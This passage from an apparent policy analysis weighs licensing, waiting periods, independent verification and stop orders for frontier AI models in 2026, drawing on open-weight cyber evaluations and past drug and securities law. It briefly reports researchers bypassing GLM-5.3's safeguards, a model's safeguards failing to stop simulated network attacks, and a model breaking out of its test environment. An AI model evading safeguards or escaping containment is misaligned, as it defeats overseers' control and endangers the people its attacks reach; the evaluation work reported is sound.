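Ergo shows how much r can vary between models. A US licensing law would have covered Amazon, so an agency could have refused to let it publish Ergo's weights. But people could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. Unless Ergo had some dangerous ability that Kimi lacked, r would have been close to 1.

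Open-weight models seem to be further behind on hacking. The best of them on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months for two older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

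Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the best US models in general ability, but it did much worse in hacking tests by the British and American governments. In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This is plausible because closed models refuse many requests about hacking, so a model trained on their answers would have less to learn from.

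Public test scores may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

To turn a lag into a value for r, suppose a dangerous model would do harm evenly over a year, by which time defenders would have repaired the faults it exploits. A substitute that arrives after three months would still do nine months' worth of harm, so r would be 75 percent.

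| Lag | Where the figure comes from | r | Gate's advantage if H is $50 billion | If H is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75% | $100 million | $2 billion |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, average for general ability | 67% | $133 million | $2.7 billion |
| 6.5 months | Barry, for hacking | 46% | $217 million | $4.3 billion |
| 9 months | Private benchmarks | 25% | $300 million | $6 billion |

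The gate costs $378 million, which is more than its benefit in every row of the $50 billion column and less than its benefit in every row of the other. The one-year figure for how long defenders need is a guess. If they needed only six months, a four-month lag would give an r of 33 percent instead of 67 percent.

### Copying and falling prices

An attacker with an open-weight model also often pays less. On the hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, which came out four months later. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The price of a given ability therefore keeps falling after the ability first spreads, which raises r for harms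 that unfold slowly.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, complicates the estimate. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to copy its Claude models. The company responded by stopping users from editing the record of a conversation, because such edits had helped copiers extract the model's reasoning. But nobody outside the company can copy the answers of a model that an agency has kept off the market. The lags in the table date from a period when the leading closed models were mostly on sale, so they probably overstate r for a model that an agency refuses.

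### What defenders can do with a few months

Supporters of licensing reply that delay is worthwhile even if the ability eventually spreads, because defenders can use the time to repair software. Defenders got such time in 2026 without a licensing rule. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own, only to a limited group that included trusted security teams. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that these teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

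By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

However, finding a vulnerability does not fix it. Epoch AI's researchers looked at security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. Using GLM-5.3, they turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A fix can show attackers where the vulnerability is before most people have installed it, so defenders lose some of the time they gain.

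A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. On this view, attacks would have increased, but the danger would not have jumped suddenly. Lambert mostly stands by the claim, though nervously, and now thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment.

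Lambert's main evidence was that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. But by the time attackers got GLM-5.3, defenders had worked with Mythos Preview for about five months, so a quiet September is weak evidence of what the same ability would have done in April. The October wave of disclosures doesn't prove that the delay failed either, because disclosures also include holes that security teams found and fixed.

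The case for delay also doesn't fully support refusal, because defenders could prepare only because they had the model. If an agency refused Larch's model outright and nobody could use it, software companies would know trouble was coming but would have to find the security holes with weaker tools.

Suppose instead that Larch gives security teams access during a four-month lag, and that their repairs halve the harm a substitute does afterwards. Then r falls from 67 to 33 percent, and the gate's advantage rises from $133 million to $267 million. That is still less than the $378 million cost, but the advantage would exceed the cost if the harm at stake were $75 billion rather than $50 billion.

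### Closing the market to unlicensed models

A government can also forbid anyone within its borders to sell or use an unlicensed model. After the foreign release in August, hospitals, banks and cloud companies would mostly obey the ban. But a criminal could download the weights and run them on a private computer, perhaps in another country. The ban therefore prevents accidents with unlicensed models, such as a wrong diagnosis, but does little about deliberate misuse.

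It also makes the gate harder to justify for cybercrime, because lawful customers lose the substitute while attackers keep it. The gate has its full cost again but only part of its benefit. In the example where the foreign model would have offset half of both, the benefit stays at $200 million while the cost rises from $189 million to $378 million. Larch would gain some protection from an unlicensed competitor, but its customers would bear the cost.

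The United States has considered restricting Chinese models several times but has avoided a general ban. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the White House held back to avoid inflaming tensions with China. In July officials were weighing security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Zhou found in October that the government had still not blacklisted the Chinese developers and had responded mainly with purchasing bans, technical defenses against copying and support for American open-weight models.

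These choices weaken the reply. A government that requires Larch to get a licence but lets American companies use unlicensed Chinese models puts its own developers at a disadvantage and leaves the capability on the market.

### Chips and cloud services

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

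Chip controls would have to work against the foreign model before August. Its developer needs many advanced chips to train it, and a shortage could postpone the release. Once the weights are public, attackers need far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it. Cloud companies in the licensing country could refuse to host it, but attackers could rent computers elsewhere or buy their own.

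The size of the training run is also a poor guide to which foreign models matter. Epoch AI estimates in its database that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. That threshold would not have covered this model even if every government had adopted and enforced it.

Chip controls do even less to stop developers from finding ways to train models more efficiently. Scher cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, which Scher considers too few to detect. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer trying to advance the frontier still needs a lot of computing power.

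The realistic aim of chip controls is to lengthen the lag. In the example with $50 billion of harm spread over a year, each extra month of lag adds about $33 million to the gate's advantage. A country would need a lag of more than eleven months for the gate to pay for itself, unless defenders also made good use of the time.

### Whether China restricts its own developers

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese government could probably do more than any other to lower r. At least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, at first held back a model's weights for safety reasons, in this case those of GLM-5.3. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says that to their knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai later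 released the weights with the weak safeguards that Fasano and colleagues describe.

The Chinese government could impose such delays itself through export controls, for example by requiring developers to get a licence before they send certain AI models abroad.

On paper, this would impose a permission requirement on developers that no American agency can reach. How much it lowered r would depend on the exemptions. If the rule did not treat publishing weights as an export, or let foreigners use the models through websites and apps, it would leave open the routes that matter most for diffusion.

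If the rule did cover open weights and Larch's foreign competitor were Chinese, officials could approve or block the release of its weights, and their decision might depend as much on commercial advantage as on safety. Such a rule would make it easier for the two governments to cooperate, because both could legally stop a release, but China would not necessarily refuse the same models as the United States.

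### Britain's fear of losing access

Governments of countries that mostly use models developed elsewhere also worry that foreign developers will stop offering them. On December 6 Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected a new law on frontier AI because it might cut off Britain's access to the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that Reynolds also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, and said that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

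The inequality leaves out this cost because it counts only refused models as unavailable. If a licensing law led developers to withhold one model in five from a country altogether, at a loss of $2 billion each, the average loss would be $400 million per model developed. That equals the gate's whole advantage before allowing for diffusion. The figures are invented, and the harm and the benefit would both be smaller for one country, but even a modest risk of withdrawal can outweigh the benefit of a licence.

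The size of the risk depends on whether developers would give up British sales to avoid the rules. Having to take tests that some of them already accept voluntarily probably wouldn't make them leave. A power to refuse a model would give them a stronger reason, especially if a British refusal might influence other governments. Labour MP Liam Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

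A country can lose access to AI models even if it passes no law of its own. The American directive against Fable 5 cut off foreign users in June, and Britain had no say in it.

The United States is in a stronger position than Britain because most of the leading developers are based there, would be subject to its licensing law, and could not easily leave their largest market. But the United States, like Britain, cannot control when Chinese companies publish weights.

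### When disclosure does not reach the developer

A duty to publish has the same gap. A developer with no staff or property in California can ignore SB 53, and the state cannot fine one that posts weights anonymously. The spread of models also reduces the benefit of disclosure at home, because attackers can switch to a foreign model even if a published study leads Larch to fix its own.

In the invented example, if r is 1, neither the gate nor disclosure prevents anything, but the gate costs the country $378 million more per model. The only cost of disclosure is preparing the report. For New York's law, the highest rough estimate of that cost was about half a million dollars in the first year.

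Governments can also fill part of the gap by testing foreign models, which they can do without the developer's permission once they have access. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their test results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

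Besides the Chrome tests, the two institutes gave Kimi K3 a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. Neither institute could have stopped the release of the weights, but security teams had these results four days before the planned date.

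A government can also put the duty on companies that use a foreign model instead of on its developer. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the administration is considering such a rule. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to disclose that on its website. Officials hope to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it is unclear whether the idea has much support within the administration. The rule would apply to companies that American law can punish, but customers would learn only where the model came from, not whether anyone had tested it or what they had found.

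## Designs between disclosure and licensing

Most 2026 federal AI bills require more than disclosure but less than a licence. They rely on mechanisms that US law already uses: waiting periods for mergers, private audits of company accounts, and orders to evacuate dangerous mines. The mechanisms differ mainly in who has to act, and by when, to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Notice and a waiting period

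Before 1976, US antitrust officials often learned of a merger only after the companies had combined. El Paso Natural Gas bought another pipeline company in 1957, and undoing the purchase took 17 years of litigation. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of a large merger and then wait, usually for 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may merge.

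In about 2 percent of cases an agency asks for more documents, and the companies cannot merge until 30 days after supplying them. To block a deal, the agency must still convince a federal judge that the merger would probably harm competition. The end of the waiting period is not approval, because the agencies may sue later.

The notice requirement matters as much as the waiting period. In 2001 Congress exempted many smaller mergers from notification but left the antitrust agencies' power to challenge them unchanged. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero and that mergers between competitors became more common in this group.

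Senator Mark Warner has proposed two AI laws with a similar period before release. His Secure AI Act of July 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The agency's guidance would not be binding, and the developer could release the model even if the tests were unfinished. The bill would therefore require a wait, as merger review does, but would not give the agency the power to object. A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

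The bill (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) defines frontier models by ability instead of training compute. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. This definition avoids the gaps in compute thresholds, but a developer might not know whether its model was covered until someone tested it.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that developers would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. The board would also set enforceable technical standards. The article doesn't mention a power to object to a particular release, but if the standards covered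 dangerous abilities, releasing a model that failed them could be illegal.

On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass this bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, as Belmore explains. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal limits on state AI laws. Merger review shows one way to give judges a role, since the agency needs a court's agreement to block a merger.

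Larch, the fictional developer, spends $40 million a month, so a 45-day wait would cost it about $60 million. It would at least know the end date in advance, unless the law let officials extend the wait by asking for more evidence.

### Private verification

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have an independent accounting firm audit their accounts, and they pay the firm themselves. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit.

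The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would set up a similar system for AI. According to the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties would increase with its size:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
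- Large developers would also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed it.
- Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

Unlike California's SB 53, the bill has the government set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could not comply by honestly describing a low standard. It also counts any loss of control over a model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. If that is right, the bill would have required OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

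IVOs would work as follows:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses an IVO after approving its methods and confirming its independence from the AI industry.
2. The developer gives its IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The review includes models the developer uses only internally.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
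4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any faults, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
5. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The IVO has to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected damage is $30 billion and it fails. No current test can distinguish a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from a 3 percent chance, so two careful IVOs could disagree about the same model.

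If an IVO finds that a model fails this test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An IVO that expected very large benefits from a model might not have to report it, even if the risk was imminent.

### Stop orders

US mine inspectors who find an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area at once, except those needed to fix the problem. The mine's operator can contest the order before an independent commission, but the area normally stays closed in the meantime. In most other workplaces, a federal safety inspector has to ask a judge to stop the work.

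The FRONTIER Act follows the approach used in mining. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict an AI model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, and "imminent" as "present or impending". This power might be broader than the word "imminent" suggests, because the Secretary could argue that a risk is present today even if the harm is years away.

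| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| How the developer can contest it | A hearing within the department | A lawsuit in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |

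Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but could also appoint the hearing officer.

Judges could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could therefore suspend Larch's model for 45 days and let the order lapse without defending the evidence in court, but could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. That is much harder for a developer to win than a merger case, where the agency has to persuade the judge first.

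Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face ten years in prison. An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people knowingly working with them, so it would not apply to others who had already downloaded open weights.

The bill would also limit improvised action like the export-control directive against Fable 5. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes stop orders as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use other powers if they gave another reason, such as foreign espionage. The Fable 5 restrictions lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have had the same effect without a published explanation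 at the time. Congress, however, would have received a copy of the order within three days.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Developers would have to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off their models and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an order, according to *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* in Tom's Hardware. Accounts differ on when officials could act. Tom's Hardware describes a power to respond when a released model causes catastrophic harm, while *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on the website of Representative Lieu's office, refers to systems that could cause such harm.

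The Senate draft reported in September might go further than either. Stan describes both a power to block unsafe models and a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. "Unsafe" could be a lower threshold than "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer could challenge a refusal in federal court. Negotiators had not settled how much power officials would have and disagreed about who should run the tests.

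Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. If the final text required those tests before release and let officials refuse permission because of the results, it would be approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. Cruz, another negotiator, said in late September that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, Everett and Gold reported.

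### A dangerous result two weeks before launch

Suppose Larch plans to launch a new model on June 15. On June 1, its own tests show that the model gives novices effective help with a biological weapon, and that they could not find this help elsewhere. Larch's managers think they can add adequate safeguards in time and want to keep the date.

| | Before June 1 | June 1 to 14 | June 15, if officials have not acted |
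|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Officials have no access to the model | Larch decides alone | Larch may release the model with a report |
| 45-day waiting period | The agency has had access since May 1 | The agency may ask for more evidence or go to court | Larch may release |
| Stop order | An IVO may be reviewing Larch | The Secretary may suspend the launch | Larch may release |
| Licence | The agency is reviewing Larch's application | The agency may refuse | Larch may not release |

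Under a disclosure-only duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act, Larch's report would have to include the test result, and officials would get any passages Larch redacted. But Larch could still publish the report on June 15 and open access the same day, as it could under SB 53.

With a waiting period modeled on merger review, the agency would have had the model for a month, so it might already have found the danger. If the agency asked for more evidence on June 10 and Larch supplied it on July 1, Larch could not release the model before July 31. The agency would have until then to persuade a judge to block the launch. This works only if the law also requires Larch to report new test results during the wait.

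A stop order requires someone to tell the Secretary. Suppose first that Larch is large enough to need an IVO, which makes the same discovery on June 1. The dates could then run as follows:

- By June 4, the IVO must refer the case to the Secretary.
- On June 8, after giving Larch a chance to fix the problem, the Secretary issues a provisional order.
- By June 18, Larch must request a hearing if it wants one. If it waits until that day, the Secretary has until July 18 to decide.
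- On July 20, the Secretary issues a final order, which lasts until October 18. Larch can now challenge the evidence in court.
- If the Secretary does not issue a final order, Larch may launch when the provisional order lapses on July 23.

But Larch, as described so far, is too small to need an IVO under the bill. The test result would not be a critical safety incident either, because nobody had stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered harm. Unless Larch or an employee warned the Secretary, officials might first learn of the danger from the report on June 15. They could then order Larch to cut off access through its servers, but they could not recall published weights. Their power to intervene would be of little use without a duty to notify them, as with the mergers that Congress exempted in 2001.

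A licensing requirement would prevent the June 15 launch unless the agency had already approved the model. If the agency had approved it on May 20, Larch would already have permission when it found the danger. To stop the launch, the law would have to require Larch to report the new result and let the agency suspend the licence quickly, a power much the same as a stop order.

### Who pays the IVO?

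Each very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO, so the IVO would have the same reason as a hired consultant to avoid alarming conclusions.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how serious this problem can be and how to reduce it. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

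The FRONTIER Act has weaker protections. Officials would receive each IVO report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not suppress it. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether IVOs were independent. The bill bars developers from tying an annual auditor's pay to the audit's result, but leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations.

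The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Without this protection, firms might refuse to do the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a reason for IVOs to be careful, which makes their independence from developers more important. Congress could copy the Gujarat system by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay them from a common fund. An assignment should probably last several years, because an IVO would need time to learn how a developer works.

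The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry opponents of an earlier draft of the bill complained about its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. Randomly assigning auditors would probably meet more resistance, because developers would have to open their systems to a firm they had not chosen.

### Nobody has to decide before release

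Third Way objects that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. This objection applies even if the IVOs are honest. An IVO must report every six months, but developers release models every few months. A developer could launch a model the week after one report, and people could use it for nearly half a year before the next was due. If an IVO concluded sooner that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have to send a supplementary report within seven days, but it would not have to examine each new model before launch.

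A large developer's framework would have to explain how the developer reviews test results before deciding whether to release a model, but no outsider would have to agree with the decision. An IVO's opinion that the safeguards were inadequate would not by itself stop a launch. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, and the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Strict rules could give IVOs something close to a veto, but the bill does not specify what the rules must contain.

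The bill's supporters can reply that most models do not need a decision, and that requiring one for every release would delay releases and block some safe models in order to catch a few dangerous ones. But they are relying on somebody to notice the dangerous ones in time. Congress could require an IVO to give its opinion on each new frontier model within, say, 21 days, after which the developer could release the model unless the Secretary had issued a stop order. The Secretary would then have the IVO's findings before launch, and a late opinion would not hold up a safe model.

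## Whether disclosure laws lead to licensing

Many people who support disclosure laws do not regard them as the final answer. They want legislators to require publication now and decide on licensing later, when officials know more. Their argument for this strategy, called transparency-first, runs as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows what a licence for frontier models should require.
2. Disclosure will produce that knowledge.
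3. A disclosure law can pass now.
4. Passing one leaves licensing open.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) supports the first two steps. Governor Newsom commissioned it from a group of experts after vetoing a stricter safety bill in 2024. The group found that outsiders knew too little about how developers test their models, and recommended published safety information, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It took no position on particular bills. In July 2025, Anthropic argued that governments needed transparency rules in the meantime because agreed safety standards could take months or years to develop.

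In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) states the fourth step explicitly, describing the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a foundation for later efforts. Bullock also thinks a federal disclosure law would help even if the reports taught officials little, because building up expert staff takes the government years and it should start before it needs them.

Developers also have a financial reason to prefer disclosure, though Anthropic has since asked for a government power to block unsafe models.

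The third step is true of some states but not yet of Congress. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, listed one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### Drugs: from honest labels to approval

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let companies sell medicines without testing them, but banned false labels and made sellers name certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the seller of a worthless cancer treatment had not broken the law, because the act covered false statements about what a medicine contained, not about what it could cure. The next year Congress banned false claims of a cure, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

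Officials drafted a stronger law in 1933, but Congress still had not passed it in 1937. That autumn a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its safety. It killed about 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. In 1938 Congress required companies to send the agency safety evidence and wait 60 days before selling a new drug.

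The move to positive approval in 1962 followed a similar course. Senator Estes Kefauver had investigated drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and opponents had weakened the resulting bill. News about thalidomide then revived the bill. Thalidomide was a safety failure, but the law's main new requirement was proof that a drug works, which Kefauver had proposed before the scandal.

Both times, a disaster led legislators to pass a bill that had already been drafted, and an agency with scientific staff was ready to carry it out. The labeling law had helped to build that agency, which supports Bullock's point about staff. But the law did much less to show what an approval rule should require. Reviewers learned more from the safety files that companies had to submit after 1938, and medical researchers developed the controlled trial largely outside the agency. The history therefore supports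 notice with a waiting period more than publication alone as a source of knowledge.

Licensing does not require an earlier disclosure law either. In 1901, contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis. The next year, Congress required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to hold a federal license, four years before it passed the labeling law.

### Securities and state environmental laws

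Securities regulation began with permission. From 1911, Kansas required companies to get a state official's approval before selling shares, and the official could refuse an unfair investment. Many states copied this "merit review". But Congress chose disclosure in the Securities Act of 1933, which required a company to file a statement about its business and wait 20 days before selling shares. Officials could stop the sale if the statement was false or incomplete, but not merely because they thought the shares were a bad investment.

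Later scandals did not lead Congress to require general approval of share issues on their merits. After Enron collapsed, Congress demanded better audits and more disclosure. In 1935 it had required approval of many share issues by electric and gas holding companies, but it repealed that law in 2005. In 1996 it also barred states from applying merit review to shares listed on the main national exchanges. Massachusetts had used such a review in 1980 to block sales of Apple's first public shares to its residents because the shares looked overpriced, which in hindsight was an expensive mistake.

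NEPA still requires agencies only to study and disclose environmental effects, and Congress has recently weakened it, so a disclosure law can also become less demanding over time. But more than a dozen states wrote their own versions, and some of these let agencies restrict or block a project because of its effects. California's law bars agencies from approving a project with significant harmful effects if a feasible alternative or safeguard would substantially reduce them. If no feasible measure would do enough, officials can still approve the project by explaining why its benefits outweigh the harm. In Washington State, Seattle refused a permit for a high-rise apartment building because of its environmental effects, and the state's supreme court upheld the refusal in 1978.

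### What separates the cases

| | First rule | What followed | Who bears most of the harm | Standard for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Honest labels | Waiting period, then approval | Patients, who cannot judge the product | Controlled trials |
| Federal securities law | Disclosure | Mostly more disclosure | Investors, who can demand a lower price for risk | None that officials agreed on |
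| NEPA | Impact statements | Weaker enforcement | Neighbors and wildlife | None in the statute |
| Some state environmental laws | Impact statements | A duty to reduce harm | Neighbors and wildlife | Feasible alternatives in the study |

Investors had disasters too, so a disaster alone does not explain the difference. Drug regulators could point to physical harm that patients had no way to foresee, and by 1962 they had a scientific method for deciding which products to refuse. In the states that strengthened their environmental laws, local officials already issued building permits, so legislators only had to tell them to act on the environmental study.

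Frontier AI could harm its users, as drugs can, and it could also harm people who never use it. But it has no accepted test comparable to a controlled trial, and no existing permit to which legislators could attach an impact statement. A disaster would probably create demand for stronger regulation than disclosure. If it happened before anyone had developed a usable test, Congress might ban too much or give officials a vague power to refuse permission for a release.

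Political attitudes can also change without a disclosure law. Bullock traces Washington's shift in 2026 to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, after which officials considered FDA-style licensing.

### Whether disclosure takes the pressure off

Critics fear that legislators who have passed a disclosure law will consider the problem solved. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders that transparency would continue to fall short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set those standards.

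The compromises that make a disclosure law easy to pass can also make it weak. Representative Don Beyer, who sponsored a House transparency bill in March 2026, said he talked to developers to "listen carefully, minimize objections", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework.

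So far, though, states have continued to pass new requirements. Illinois passed its law less than a year after California and added independent audits. These go further than disclosure, although Bullock doubts that they will work well, because developers pay the auditors and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules. The evidence covers only about a year and a few states, but it does not suggest that the first law ended demand for more regulation.

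### When a federal law stops the states

That progress depends on states being free to act. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock expected judges to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. On that reading, the draft could override many laws beyond frontier safety, including California's AB 2013. Bullock worried most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, and called the draft the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance.

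The sponsors developed the FRONTIER Act from that draft and introduced it on July 23. Its override is narrower than the draft's. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate how people deploy and use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

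This comes close to the exchange Bullock would accept, in which federal rules replace state rules on the same subjects. But it would stop other states from doing what Illinois did. The summary does not list licensing among the forbidden duties, but a developer could argue that a state licence based on test results amounts to outside verification. It is also unclear how long the override would last. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported a three-year limit in September, while the July summary mentions none.

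The White House has a broader objection to state laws. Its March framework said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The objection has some merit, since fifty different licences would be hard to administer. But it supports a federal licence as much as a federal disclosure law, and Congress can remove the states' power to refuse permission without creating a federal one, as it did in securities law.

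### The agency that reads the reports

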